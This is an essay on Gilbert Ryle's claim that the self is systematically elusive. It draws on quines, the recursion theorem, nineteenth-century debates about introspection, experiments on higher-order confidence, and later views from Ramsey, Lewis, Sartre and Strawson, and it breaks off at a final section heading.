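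This doesn't obviously get rid of the regress. If the hearing is aware of the whole of itself, it must include an awareness of its own self-awareness, an awareness of that awareness, and so on. Brentano has only one act, but that act may now have to represent infinitely many things, a problem that resembles Ryle's unclosed brackets. A defender could reply that a person can be aware of something without being separately aware of each of its parts, just as she can refer to "this sentence" without listing its words. I think this reply works, but it means the secondary awareness can't be a full description.

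Ryle would have rejected Brentano's view anyway. He says we should not think of self-consciousness as a torch that lights itself up with its own beams, reflected from a mirror inside it. His positive reason is that people find out about themselves by the same fallible methods they use to find out about others. This is a reason to doubt that we need Brentano's secondary awareness, but it does not show that such awareness is impossible. The regress doesn't prove that such awareness exists, either, because we can escape the regress by denying, as Ryle does, that every mental act is conscious.

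Brentano's secondary awareness falls outside Ryle's argument. Brentano denied that people can observe their present mental acts, and held that they can observe only an act's primary object. He thought that rage cools when the angry person tries to observe it, as Hume thought of panic. So on his view a man may be aware of his rage while he is in it, but he can't study, criticise or mock it until later. Philosophers now often call such awareness pre-reflective. If it exists, some acts are about themselves in Brentano's sense, but they are not comments on themselves.

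### A program that prints its own text

A description of oneself can be complete, at least if it is a description of a text. Consider this instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will print the instruction itself, word for word. It uses the same words twice, once as a command and once as the text the command works on. It therefore doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

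Programmers call a program that does this a quine, after the American logician W. V. Quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores a pattern under the name s. The second half prints the pattern with a quoted copy of itself in place of %r. The double percent sign prints as a single one, and the output is exactly the line above.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem. Suppose a mechanical procedure turns every program into a program, possibly a different one. Then at least one program behaves exactly like the program it is turned into. In effect, a programmer can write any program as though it already had access to its own text.

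Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses Kleene's theorem to give a short proof that some program prints its own description. Let every program have a number that serves as its description. For any number y, we can write a program that ignores its input and prints y, and we can calculate that program's number, r(y), from y. By the theorem, for some number n, program n behaves exactly like program r(n). Since program r(n) prints n, program n also prints n, its own number.

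Svozil adds that a system with a complete description of itself still can't always predict what it will do. No general method exists for working out whether a program will ever stop, even from its full text. He also argues that a system can't measure itself completely if every measurement changes the result it is meant to record. A quine avoids this problem because printing its text doesn't change the text. A diarist can sometimes allow for the change. If her diary has eleven entries, adding "This diary has eleven entries" makes that sentence false, but she can write "This is the twelfth entry" instead. She can't correct "This page is blank" in the same way, because it is false on any page where she writes it.

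A quine prints only the program's text, though, whereas the act is a particular run of the program, on a particular machine at a particular time. A program could also describe its run by printing its own text together with the information that the machine had started it from the beginning without any input. If the machine works properly, that determines every step of the run, including the steps that do the printing. But the program can't print a separate line for every step. If each line takes at least two steps to print, a run of a thousand steps can produce at most five hundred lines.

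So if "describe fully" means "give enough information to work everything out", an act can describe itself fully, provided that everything goes to plan. If it means "mention each step separately", the diarist's difficulty still applies.

### Checking and correcting

The proviso that everything goes to plan is important. Suppose a program keeps a log of what it does, and adds the line "This line was saved correctly." If the disk works, the line will be there and will be true, but if the disk fails, the line will be missing or incomplete. In a sense, the line is self-verifying, as "I exist" is. Anyone who can read it knows that it was saved, though they would know that equally well whatever the line said.

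The program has not confirmed anything, because it produced the words before it could check whether the disk had stored them. To check, it has to read the line back after writing it. It can then log the result, but that adds a new line, which it has not yet read back. It can therefore confirm in its log that every line except the last was saved.

A real check has to be able to fail. If the line "This line was saved correctly" is not saved at all, it never appears in the log, so no one can read it there as a false report. A check also has to come after the result it checks. Theaetetus guessed that Socrates would not hear his remark. The remark was true of itself when he made it, but he found that out only when Socrates asked him to repeat it.

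Correction is similar. A writer can point out her own mistake with "This sentence contains a speling mistake", but the mistake is still there. She can write a different sentence, but if she corrects this one, it no longer contains the mistake she was pointing out. Ryle makes a related point that we can't give someone advice and, in the same breath, advise him how to take it. People do say "Take this advice with a pinch of salt", and they may mean the warning to cover itself. But then the hearer should be a little sceptical about being sceptical, and he still doesn't know how much of the advice to follow.

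Acts that correct themselves are easier to find among acts that take some time. A singer holding a long note may hear that she is flat and raise the pitch before the note ends. If we count the note as one act, it has corrected itself. But the later part corrected the earlier part, and she can't correct the last instant by singing that instant differently.

Ryle's statement that a commentary "must always be silent about" itself is false, since the tourist, Theaetetus and the diarist with the pencil all say something true about the very remarks they are making. But we can repair his proof by replacing "is about" with "checks", where checking an act means finding out how it turned out, by a method that could have given a different answer. Because a check has to come after the result, no act can check itself, and acts cannot check one another in a loop. So if there have been only finitely many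 acts, at least one of them has not been checked.

The repaired argument still applies to the book reviewers. A critic can write that her own review is unfair, and may be right, without reviewing it as she reviewed the book. The argument also supports Ryle's claim that no one's verdict on himself is beyond criticism. It gives weaker support to his explanation of why "I" is elusive. He says that a woman who tries to describe everything she has done up to now must leave out her describing. But she can include it by ending with "and now I am describing it", though she can't yet include whether she has described it well.

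## Is what escapes only a matter of timing?

The proof needs the acts to be finite in number and to form a one-way order, but that order need not be in time. Making a comment at the same time as the act it is about would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. Ryle makes lateness sound like the only trouble when he says that the singing-master who parodies himself is "always a day late for the fair", though every day he reaches the place where yesterday's fair was. This suggests that each act escapes comment only until the next act, which comments on it but escapes comment in turn.

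### Comte, Mill and James

Philosophers argued about the timing of self-observation long before Ryle. In the first volume of his *Course of Positive Philosophy* (1830), the French philosopher Auguste Comte attacked psychologists who claimed to study the intellect by looking inward. He objected that a thinker cannot split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches, because the observing organ would be the same organ it was supposed to observe.

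Comte thought a man could to some extent observe his own passions, such as anger, because he believed that passion and observation had different organs in the brain. His objection was therefore about anatomy, and it would not rule out one organ of reasoning observing another if a person had two.

John Stuart Mill gave two replies in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865). The first is that people can attend to several things at once, though less well to each. The second is that they can study a thought from memory a moment later, while it is still fresh. Mill believed that most of our best knowledge of our own thinking comes this way. Ryle's idea of retrospection, published 84 years later, is much the same.

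William James discussed this exchange in chapter VII of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) and largely sided with Mill, but he warned that looking back can change what one is looking at. Someone who says "I feel angry" is now in the state of saying so, and naming the anger has already weakened it. In chapter IX he compared trying to observe a passing thought to seizing a spinning top to catch its motion, or turning up the gas quickly enough to see how the darkness looks. In chapter X he agreed with the English philosopher Shadworth Hodgson that the present moment of consciousness is the darkest in the whole series. James allowed that this moment may feel its own existence, but wrote that "nothing can be known about it till it be dead and gone".

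James even had something like penultimacy. He thought that each passing thought adopts the earlier ones as its own and is adopted in turn by the next, with no permanent self that owns them all. At any moment, then, the thought doing the adopting has not yet been adopted.

The top and the gas lamp illustrate a different problem from the darkness of the present moment. Seizing the top stops it, so a gentler method of observation might work better. But a gentler method wouldn't help if the present thought has to be over before anyone can know about it.

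### What Ryle adds

Mill's reply works against Comte but not against Ryle. A man who remembers at ten o'clock how he reasoned at nine doesn't have to split himself in two, because he can give the earlier reasoning his full attention. But his remembering is a further act, which he has not yet remembered.

Comte, Mill and James asked how a mind can observe itself. Ryle's argument also covers practical acts, such as scolding. Suppose a father snaps at his daughter and that evening scolds himself for half an hour over one sharp word. He may know what he is doing, so Comte's difficulty about observation need not arise. But the scolding was too harsh, and he may need to be told so. If he tells himself so, he has given himself another rebuke, which may also be too harsh, or too gentle.

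The difficulty also doesn't depend on a shortage of attention, as Ryle's complaint against introspection did. However attentive the father is, he can't use a rebuke to find out whether that same rebuke did any good, because he can only check the result after it happens.

### Reviewing an act while it is still going on

Ryle's non-identity premise requires a review and the act it reviews to be different acts, but it doesn't require them to happen at different times. Suppose a woman giving a speech notices that she is talking too fast. Her noticing is about her speaking, and she does both at once. Ryle might describe this as a quick look back at her last few words, but he admits that people can perhaps divide their attention. A football commentator also describes a match while the players are still playing it.

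This example shows that the act that escapes comment need not be the present one, or even the last to finish. She has already commented on the speech, which continues for another three minutes, but nothing has been said about her noticing, which is over in a second. As with the man who ordered himself on Monday to write Tuesday's apology, the act without a comment is the highest in the order of acts about acts, but not the last in time.

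A check is more restricted than a comment. Two minutes into her speech, the woman can check how fast she has spoken so far, but not whether the whole speech went well. Like the singer who corrects a long note, she is always checking a part that is already over, even if only by a fraction of a second.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that introspection was a kind of simultaneous review. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he argued that mental states are states of the brain, and that in introspection one part of the brain scans another. This answers Comte, because the observing organ is different from the one it observes. No scanner can scan itself, though a second scanner may scan it. Armstrong also argued that introspection is fallible, because a scanner is distinct from what it scans and so can misrepresent it.

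Suppose a brain has three scanners, all working at noon. Scanner 1 monitors a pain, scanner 2 monitors scanner 1, and scanner 3 monitors scanner 2. Nothing monitors scanner 3. We could add a fourth scanner, but then nothing would monitor that one. The last scanner goes unmonitored because there are finitely many scanners and they form a row, not because of any delay. It would still go unmonitored if signals between the scanners took no time.

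### Two acts about each other

Scanners need not form a row, because two scanners could scan each other. Similarly, when someone washes their hands, each hand washes the other, so both get clean although neither washes itself.

Suppose two security guards, Ann and Ben, sit in different rooms, and each watches the other on a screen. They form a loop, like the two critics who reviewed each other's drafts, and only the ordering premise rules it out. Neither guard has to wait for the other to finish.

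The case looks different if the picture takes time to travel between the rooms, say a tenth of a second. At noon, Ann sees what Ben was doing a tenth of a second earlier, when he was seeing what she had been doing a tenth of a second before that. If we divide each guard's watching into pieces a tenth of a second long, each piece shows the other guard's previous piece, so the sequence runs back into the past instead of forming a loop. Neither guard has yet seen the other's latest piece. A faster cable would shorten the unseen pieces but could not remove them, because signals take time to travel, which is a physical limit rather than a logical one.

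A single performer might avoid the delay by planning both acts in advance. Suppose a pianist writes two phrases to play together. The left hand mocks the right hand's slowness by playing more slowly still, and the right hand mocks the left hand's loudness by playing even louder. Ryle says a mimic must know what he is mimicking and use that knowledge, and the pianist does this for both phrases. Each phrase has a parody, and neither parodies itself. But neither phrase mocks his planning, so there is still an act without a parody, this time the earliest one.

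The guards needed no such plan, so not every loop leaves an act out in this way. But checking each other is harder than watching each other. Suppose each guard has to report whether the other's report is correct, and both write "The other guard's report is correct." The reports could both be right or both be wrong, and nothing else in the building settles which. Neither guard has checked anything. To check, Ann would need Ben's finished report before she wrote hers, and Ben would need hers before he wrote his. So time explains why checks can run in only one direction.

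### Reviews that get shorter and shorter

The impossible singer, whose notes kept halving in length, had a parody for every note, although each parody came after its note. Suppose a woman drops a plate and reviews what she did at the same quickening pace. She spends half a minute on the first review, a quarter of a minute reviewing that review, and so on. By the time she has finished n reviews, she has spent

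1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ minutes.

This is always less than a minute, so she finishes each review, and then a review of it, before the minute is up.

If we interrupt her after 59 seconds, she has finished five reviews and is partway through the sixth, so she has not finished reviewing the fifth. Whenever we interrupt her, there is likewise a review she has not finished reviewing. Ryle's claim that at no stage would all the reviews have received notices is therefore true at every moment before the minute is up, but false when it ends, because by then she has followed every review with a review of it.

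One might object that nobody could finish an infinite series of tasks, even in principle. In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson asked about a lamp that someone switches on and off at ever shorter intervals in the same way. It seems that the lamp can't be on at the end of the minute, because each time it came on someone then switched it off, and that it can't be off either, because each time it went off someone then switched it on. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the story settles the lamp's state at every moment before the minute ends, but not at the end itself. The series of reviews has no such gap, because each review is itself reviewed before the minute is up.

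The woman's difficulty is physical, not logical. Her sixteenth review would have to take less than a millisecond, about as long as a single nerve impulse lasts. Even if she finished the series and then thought "Now I have reviewed them all", that thought would need a new series of reviews.

An infinite row of Armstrong's scanners would also leave nothing out, and they could all work at once. It resembles the mind with infinitely many onion-skins of consciousness that Ryle thought absurd. If people had such minds, every layer would be the object of another layer, and Ryle could not explain the elusiveness of "I" by saying that some layer is always left out. So his explanation depends on people's minds being finite.

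I think Ryle's phrase "logically condemned" is therefore too strong for the conclusion that something is always left out. Logic rules out a check that checks itself, but to show that some act always goes unchecked, we also need other facts, including that people can perform only finitely many acts in a given time. The delay before each review doesn't explain why some act always goes unchecked, since the woman in the halving series is late with every review and still misses nothing.

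### What a later review can recover

Ryle points out that any act can be the target of a later comment, but that does not mean anyone will make one. People never review most of what they do, and when they do review something, they have to rely on a fallible memory.

Most people, for example, could not say in the morning what their last thought was the night before. No rule of logic prevented them from reviewing it, but they fell asleep first and had forgotten it by morning. Nobody reviews the last act of their own life, either. The diarist who died after her last entry left it for her biographer to review, but if a person's last act is a silent thought, there may be nothing for anyone else to review.

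Lateness also matters more in some cases than in others. A man can still describe yesterday's quarrel today, though he may get some of it wrong. But if he only notices today that he was shouting, he has missed his chance to lower his voice. He can apologise or resolve to do better, but these are new acts with new purposes. So even if he could review every practical act perfectly the next day, some reviews would come too late to correct the act.

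### How many orders people can climb

In *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022) tested how far people can go in judging their own judgements. They studied 12 experienced observers, including three of the paper's authors. On each trial, an observer saw two striped patches for half a second and said which had the wider stripes. The experimenters set the difficulty separately for each observer, and the observers were right 78 per cent of the time on average.

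The experimenters called the answer about the stripes a first-order decision. The observer then made a second-order decision by reporting high or low confidence in that answer. After two such trials, the observer made a third-order decision about which of the two confidence reports had better matched how well they had done. They then made a fourth-order decision by reporting high or low confidence in that choice. Each observer completed 800 trials, or 400 pairs.

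The third-order question is about which of two confidence reports was better, which can differ from which answer the observer felt surer about. Suppose she was plainly guessing on one trial and reported low confidence, and on the next she reported high confidence but had nearly said low. The low report is probably the better one, because she was in no doubt that she was guessing. All 12 observers sometimes preferred a low report to a high one, which suggests that they understood the question.

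Recht and colleagues found that the observers did better than chance even at the fourth order. They compared each observer with a computer model of an ideal observer, which had equally good evidence about the stripes but used it perfectly. The observers came fairly close to the ideal at the second order and on average fell further behind at the third and fourth, though some did better at a higher order than at a lower one.

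The researchers explained this with two kinds of noise. One corrupts the evidence and so affects every later judgement, while the other affects only the current response. But their data did not strongly favour this explanation. One measure of fit that penalises complexity was almost the same for the two-noise model as for a simpler model with one kind of noise.

People can keep asking how good their last judgement was, but the answers soon become almost useless. Even the ideal observer gets closer to chance with each order, because every judgement draws on the same half-second look at the stripes. Recht and colleagues estimated that it could take up to 8,000 trials to distinguish an ideal observer from a random one at the fifth order about as precisely as at the third.

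Ten of the observers came back for further sessions, and in one of these they gave only the first- and second-order responses. After the researchers adjusted for changes in how well the observers saw the stripes, the confidence reports were about as good as before. So having to make higher-order judgements as well did not noticeably harm the lower-order ones. This does not settle Mill's dispute with Comte about divided attention, because the observers always made their judgements one after another.

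In *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023) asked whether confidence in one's confidence is a separate kind of judgement. They analysed results from 36 of the 40 people they recruited online. Each participant decided which of two squares contained more dots, with 100 in one and 85 in the other. In one set of 400 trials, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In another 400, they rated their confidence as low or high, then rated their certainty about that rating as low or high.

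Participants' confidence ratings were a better guide to whether they had counted correctly when they were certain of those ratings. On a scale where 1 is about as good as their eyesight allowed, the ratings scored 0.96 when participants were certain of them and 0.46 when they were not. But the researchers got almost the same result from the single four-point rating. When they treated ratings of 1 and 4 as ones the participant was certain of, and 2 and 3 as ones the participant was not, the scores were 0.98 and 0.45. The extra question also added no detectable noise.

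Zheng and colleagues concluded that one system probably makes both judgements. The extra question may not have been a third-order question, though. It asked people who had reported high confidence whether they were absolutely confident or just had a strong feeling, which sounds like a request for a more precise confidence rating. If so, two answers can carry the same information as one, and we can't count someone's answers to find out which order of judgement they have reached.

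In *Knowing that you know that you know?*, Sherman and Seth (2024) analysed data from 30 participants who compared two groups of dots and then predicted their grade for each answer, from A to D, as if it were an exam. After each pair of trials, participants chose the one on which their predicted grade had better matched their real result. They chose correctly 68 per cent of the time, and about 60 per cent of the time when they had predicted the same grade for both.

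Participants could have succeeded at this without judging their confidence at all. They were usually right about the dots, so choosing the exam they felt surer about would often have given the correct answer. Sherman and Seth therefore measured how well the predicted grades separated right answers from wrong ones. The grades did this slightly better on the exams that participants chose, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers used only pairs with grades of B or C. Sherman and Seth suggest that participants were partly following a simple rule of trusting an A or a D over a B or a C.

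Sherman and Seth reanalysed the data from the striped patches and found a broadly similar pattern. When they used only pairs in which the observer had reported the same confidence twice, the advantage for the chosen trials was no longer statistically significant. But the advantage had shrunk only from 0.05 to 0.04, while its standard error had grown from 0.01 to 0.03. With just 12 observers, the loss of significance is weak evidence that the ability had gone.

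Trusting extreme grades is also a decent rule. The ideal observer in the striped-patch study did something very similar when it chose the trial on which the evidence was further from the borderline between low and high confidence. Ryle would not have minded if people judged their own confidence by a rule of thumb, since he thought they judged other people's in much the same way. Psychologists are still studying how people make these judgements, for example in *Meta-metacognition* (Schwartz, Sundelin and Jemstedt, 2026).

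The 12 observers of the striped patches made 4,800 fourth-order decisions between them. The experimenters assessed them all but never asked the observers to. If they had, they would have collected 4,800 fifth-order decisions that no observer had assessed.

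## Does the argument explain the elusive self or leave it out?

Ryle thought his argument left nothing mysterious about "I". Suppose a woman spends Monday evening writing down everything she did that day. When she finishes, her account leaves out the writing of its last few lines, but she can add that on Tuesday. If she felt on Monday night that something had escaped her, she was right, but what escaped her was only a few minutes of writing, which anyone in the room could have watched.

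For Ryle, today's self is harder to describe than yesterday's or another person's only because an act of self-commentary cannot comment on itself. He concludes that we need not treat what the commentary misses as "any kind of ultimate mystery".

On this view, the self's elusiveness is metaphysically harmless because it gives no reason to believe in a special entity behind the word "I", although an act that nobody has reviewed may still do practical harm. But Ryle assumes that a complete record of what someone did, thought and felt would be a complete account of that person, and his critics deny this.

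### The hunter and the hunt

Ryle's argument shows that when someone comments on everything she has done, she leaves out at least one act, the comment itself. But the child who asked "Who or what am I?" wanted to know about himself, not about his latest act. A comment can be about a person without being about itself. For example, "I weigh nine stone" is about the speaker, though it doesn't mention her act of saying so.

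Ryle moves from acts to persons when he writes "His quarry was the hunter". But the non-identity premise is only about acts. It doesn't rule out acts that are about the person performing them, and people wash, weigh and insure themselves every day. If the quarry is a person, the argument doesn't show that the hunter can't catch him. It applies only if he is hunting for his own act of hunting.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the American philosopher John Perry describes catching himself in this way. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went round, but he couldn't catch up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, and he rearranged the sack in his cart.

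Perry's story suggests another explanation of what the child feels is missing. Perry could have known the untidy shopper's name, height and exact position and still have kept looking for him, because he didn't know that he himself was that shopper. More names and measurements would not have told him this. The child may similarly feel that his surname, age and nationality leave out the fact that he is the boy they describe. Like Ryle's explanation, this one doesn't require an extra self, just as Perry's story has no second shopper. But it differs from Ryle's because what Perry didn't know had nothing to do with which of his acts came last.

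Ryle's argument explains why today is harder to describe than yesterday, but not why some people find yesterday's "I" just as puzzling as today's. If self-commentary leaves out only the latest act, a complete account of an earlier day should leave nobody puzzled. Suppose a woman keeps a record of everything she does, including writing the record. By Wednesday it covers all of Monday, yet she can still read it and wonder where it mentions the one who did these things. Hume, who found no self among his perceptions, would not have found one among last week's either.

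### Looking for the wrong sort of thing

A follower of Ryle would reply that every line of the woman's record mentions her, whether it is about getting up, missing the bus or writing to her aunt. If she wants another line about the one who did all this, she is like the visitor who has seen the colleges and asks to see the University. *The I in Me*, a review in the London Review of Books, describes a similar view, on which "I" refers to the human being who says it, and this human being, whom everyone can see, is the subject of all her thoughts and feelings.

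This is a good reply, but it relies on Ryle's account of persons and index words, and the argument about commentary does little to support it. A ghost that commented on its own thoughts one at a time would, like the singing-master, always have one comment left to make. The argument therefore can't show that people are not ghosts. It does show that we can't infer a ghost merely because something always escapes comment, which is enough for a modest version of Ryle's claim.

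Ryle had other explanations of why people can't find things in their own minds. Earlier in *The Concept of Mind*, he considers philosophers who find their own seeing elusive. A man can spot a hawk but never seems to find his seeing of it. Ryle answers that "see" works like "win". A runner who wins a race doesn't do any extra running called winning, because "win" describes how the running turned out. Similarly, "see" means that the man's looking succeeded, so there is no separate act of seeing for him to find, even if he waits until the next day.

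Ryle returned to the subject in his later essays on thinking. One of the last was *Courses of Action or the Uncatchableness of Mental Acts*, which he wrote about two years before his death and which the journal *Philosophy* published in 2000. It begins with the complaint that we always fail when we try to describe how we were mentally occupied while thinking. Ryle compares us to a boy at the zoo who follows a sign marked "Mammals" and photographs a lion, a wolf and an otter, but can't find a mammal to photograph. He can't photograph danger either, although there are notices about it everywhere.

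Ryle suggests that thinking something over is like dieting or training a puppy. Someone who trains a puppy whistles to it, rewards it and scolds it over several weeks, but none of these acts is the training, which Ryle calls a course of action. He remarks that a snapshot can't show an explorer exploring, though a film might. Similarly, a woman working on a problem may mutter a phrase, draw a diagram and cross it out. It would be a mistake to ask which of these acts was the thinking, or to suppose that the thinking was a further act she performed in private.

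"Higher order" means something different in this essay than in the book. In the book, a parody is of a higher order than a note because the parody is about the note. In the essay, puppy-training is of a higher order than whistling because the trainer whistles in order to train the puppy, though the training isn't a comment on the whistling. An act is elusive in the book because nobody has commented on it yet, whereas in the essay we can't find the thinking in any single act because it is spread over many. Ryle also admits that no rules settle what counts as one action, so it may not always be clear which act a commentary leaves out.

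The later explanation accounts better for the woman's puzzle about Monday, because it applies to yesterday as much as to today. When she looks through her record for an item that is herself, she may be making the boy's mistake at the zoo. But a person is not a course of action. Someone has to train the puppy, and we can still ask what that someone is. Ryle would say she is a human being, which is probably right, but the zoo story doesn't prove it.

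### Ramsey and the series

The philosopher of religion Ian Ramsey borrowed Ryle's phrase for the title of his article *The systematic elusiveness of 'I'* (1955). He wanted to defend talk about God against philosophers who called it meaningless because no observation could confirm or refute it. Dolley explains in *'God,' 'I' and Ian Ramsey* that Ramsey replied that talk about oneself is similarly odd. When someone says "I can see a table over there", we can observe the table, but the "I" is as hard to identify by observation as God is. Even the strictest of these philosophers still said "I", so they could not reject talk about God for that reason alone.

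According to Tilley (2007), in *The Systematic Elusiveness of God*, Ramsey challenged only Ryle's argument about identity, and later remarked that Ryle might not be troubled by the claim that "I" has a status all its own. Ali (2015), in *Ryle and the Immediacy of First-Person Authority*, quotes Ramsey as saying that "I", "as systematically elusive", is no more elusive than an infinite series is to someone who lists its terms one by one, and that "There is no more to it than that."

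Ali thinks Ramsey himself holds that the elusiveness is only a delay in time. But the words "as systematically elusive" suggest that Ramsey is describing how much Ryle's argument can explain. He clearly thinks there is more to "I", since he says in *Freedom and Immortality*, which Pye (1979) quotes in *A study of the doctrines of freedom and immortality*, that when we make a free decision, "I" covers "more than all language about objects". He probably accepted that our comments on ourselves form an endless series, but denied that the series fully explains why "I" is elusive.

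The comparison with an infinite series doesn't help Ramsey show this, because we can fail to reach the end of a series even if there is nothing beyond its terms. Nobody can finish listing the even numbers, but "twice a whole number" describes every one of them. Similarly, "each comment is about the one before" describes every comment in the singing-master's series after the first, including those he hasn't made yet.

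Ramsey relied instead on what he called disclosures, experiences in which a person suddenly sees a situation in a new way. Dolley compares them to seeing the point of a joke, and says the person sees a deeper significance in what was already there, not an additional non-material thing. Ramsey may therefore have been closer to Ryle than to Descartes. Pye quotes Ramsey's example of a wink on the promenade at New Brighton, which includes the same eyelid movement that cleans the eye but is not only that movement.

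Ryle also discusses winks in his 1968 lecture *The Thinking of Thoughts*, where he compares a boy whose eyelid twitches with another who winks at a friend. The two movements may look alike. Ryle says that the second boy has a message to send and a code to send it in, but that he does only one thing. He and Ramsey agree that a wink is more than the movement of an eyelid, but Ramsey thinks that the rest goes beyond all language about objects. Yet an ordinary sentence such as "He winked to warn his friend that the teacher was coming" seems to describe it well enough.

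Dolley objects that a disclosure may disclose nothing. A thirsty traveller may see water that turns out to be a mirage, and people sometimes realise that they had missed the point after all. Dolley thinks disclosures of persons are more trustworthy than religious ones, because everybody has them and people mostly agree about what they find. But their agreement is about the existence of ordinary people, which Ryle never doubted.

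### Knowing oneself without a description

The Welsh philosopher H. D. Lewis defended the view that Ryle attacked. In the chapter *Ryle and Descartes* of his published Gifford Lectures, he says that he has no serious quarrel with Ryle's summary of the official doctrine, since it is more or less what he believes. He thinks that mental activity seems unreal only to people who expect it to resemble a physical object. Ryle also thinks that people who search for the self are looking for the wrong sort of thing, but he concludes that there is nothing further to find, while Lewis concludes that there is something of a different sort.

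In *The Elusive Self*, Lewis argues that each person knows himself in having any experience at all. A rescuer who hears screaming from a collapsed house may not know who is in pain. A victim in the dark may even wonder whether the blood he feels is his own or his neighbour's. But if he feels a pain, he can't wonder whose pain it is. Lewis finds that the "I" that has the pain can't be described, and says, "I am aware of myself in being myself."

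Ryle's argument does not rule out this awareness, because the awareness isn't a commentary. The victim can have it without saying or thinking anything about himself. But he learns nothing from it that he could tell anyone else. Bernard Williams complained that a philosopher who appeals to such ultimate facts is running out of arguments, and Lewis answered that arguments have to run out somewhere.

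Metzler, a student in Lewis's 1978 seminar at Emory University, put the objection more precisely. If each self differs from the others only in being uniquely itself, nobody can say what the difference is. Lewis replied that there was more to him than uniqueness, and that he was unique because of what he knew himself to be, although he couldn't say anything more about it. He accepted that he could not know another person in this way, and he thought the same was true of dogs and worms, if they feel anything.

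A simpler explanation may be that the victim can't be wrong about whose pain he feels because he doesn't have to pick anyone out. Similarly, a man lost in the hills who says "It's raining here" may have mistaken mist for rain, but he can't have picked out the wrong place as "here", because he didn't have to pick one out. Nobody concludes from this that he must be acquainted with some hidden feature of the hillside.

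Lewis would reply that this leaves out the feeling. The pain hurts the victim, whereas being on a hillside need not feel like anything. That is true, and it shows that someone is in pain. But Lewis also believes in a self that stays the same through all a person's experiences, and would have been the same even if every one of them had been different. The victim can't tell from a moment of pain alone that he is the same person who had a toothache last March, because for that he needs at least his memory.

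Lewis has a separate argument, taken from Kant, that the self lasts because we could make no sense of what passes before us unless the same person continued from one experience to the next. He calls this argument unanswerable as far as it goes, and it may be. But Ryle could accept it, since a human being with a surname and a body also continues from one experience to the next.

### Awareness that is not a second act

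Phenomenologists, who study experience from the point of view of the person having it, defend the pre-reflective awareness described in the earlier discussion of Brentano. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a man counting the cigarettes in a case. His attention is on the cigarettes, but if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre concludes that the man was aware of counting all along. He thinks this awareness can't have been a second act, because that would start the regress Brentano wanted to avoid.

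Ryle would say that the man, like the whistler, was merely ready to say what he was doing. A prompt answer can't show which explanation is right. If someone asks a reader whether her left foot is warm, she may answer immediately, although she hadn't noticed her foot until then. Sartre could say that she was faintly aware of it all along, but she would have answered just as quickly if the question had made her aware of it.

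Phenomenologists also disagree about what this awareness is of. In an earlier essay, *The Transcendence of the Ego*, Sartre says that when he runs after a streetcar there is no "I" in his experience, only the streetcar he has to catch. The "I" appears when he reflects. On this view, pre-reflective awareness of an act need not include awareness of a self. The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi, in *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005), describes the opposite view, on which someone watching a Bergman film is aware of the film, of its being watched, and of being the one watching it. Zahavi himself believes in a minimal self, which is the way each experience is present to the person who has it, rather than a separate thing behind experience.

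Galen Strawson, in *Radical self-awareness* (2010), tries to get from the act to the subject by argument. He uses Ryle's phrase for the view he rejects, that a subject can never be aware of itself as it is at that very moment. His argument for the commonest kind of self-awareness has three premises:

- All awareness includes awareness of itself.
- Awareness is a property of a subject.
- To be aware of a property of something is to be aware of that thing.

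If a woman is aware of a bell, then by the first premise she is also aware of her awareness. That awareness is a property of hers, so by the third premise she is aware of herself. She need not attend to herself, and Strawson says the same is true of sea snails if they are aware of anything.

The third premise links awareness of an act to awareness of its subject, but this helps the woman very little. Someone who sees the colour of an apple sees the apple. In the sense the premise requires, a girl who feels a cat's warmth through a blanket is aware of the cat, even if she thinks it is a hot-water bottle. Similarly, someone could be aware of himself at every moment and still have no idea what he is. The child could have this kind of self-awareness and go on asking his question.

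Strawson agrees that the argument depends mostly on its first premise. He considers whether the awareness of awareness might come a moment later, as Ryle's retrospection does. He replies that no later awareness would then follow the last moment of any stretch of awareness, so if the premise is true, awareness must include awareness of itself at the time. Ryle likewise noticed that at any moment the singing-master has sung one note he has yet to parody, but Ryle didn't conclude that this note must parody itself. Strawson's reply therefore gives Ryle no reason to accept the premise, and Strawson claims only that his reply holds if the premise is true.

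Strawson finds the premise difficult at first but compelling on reflection, and he cites Descartes, Locke, Brentano, Husserl and Sartre in its favour. In *Self-intimation*, he calls it very paradoxical that awareness should need to be aware of itself to be awareness at all, since it seems that it would have to exist before it could be its own object. But he suggests that awareness may be its own object without any reflection.

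Strawson also holds that people can, in exceptional cases, attend to themselves in the present moment. He thinks those who deny this assume that what a subject takes as its object can't be the thing doing the taking. Ryle's premise is about acts, so it doesn't support this assumption about subjects, which needs its own argument. Another objection is that the brain takes time to work, so all self-awareness must come slightly late. Strawson answers that this may be like saying that we never feel a pain as it is now. His comparison has some force, but it doesn't show that anyone can check how well she is attending to herself while she is doing it, because checking would still take a further act of attention.

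Strawson's subject, which he calls the thin subject, exists only as long as the experience does, so it is also not what most people mean by "myself". None exists during dreamless sleep, and a new one begins after every break in experience. Strawson says that most of his claims would also apply to a lasting structure in the brain. He is a materialist, so he isn't reviving Descartes' immaterial mind, but the London Review of Books notes that his book *Selves* argues that selves exist and are not human beings.

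Lewis and Strawson both start from the idea that there can be no pain unless someone feels it. Lewis concludes that the self lasts a lifetime and perhaps longer, while Strawson concludes that it may last less than a day. We can't tell which of them is right merely from feeling a pain. Strawson also disagrees with Zahavi about what self-awareness is like. In *Self-awareness* (2022), he denies that it involves any experience of "me-ness" or "mine-ness".

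William James had already found that we can feel the self without knowing what it is. *Subjectivity as Self-Acquaintance* quotes his claim that we feel the innermost self directly, and that it is fully present at any moment of consciousness. But when James examined this feeling in himself, he reported that it consisted mainly of small movements in his head and throat.

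## Does it follow that nobody can predict their own next act?

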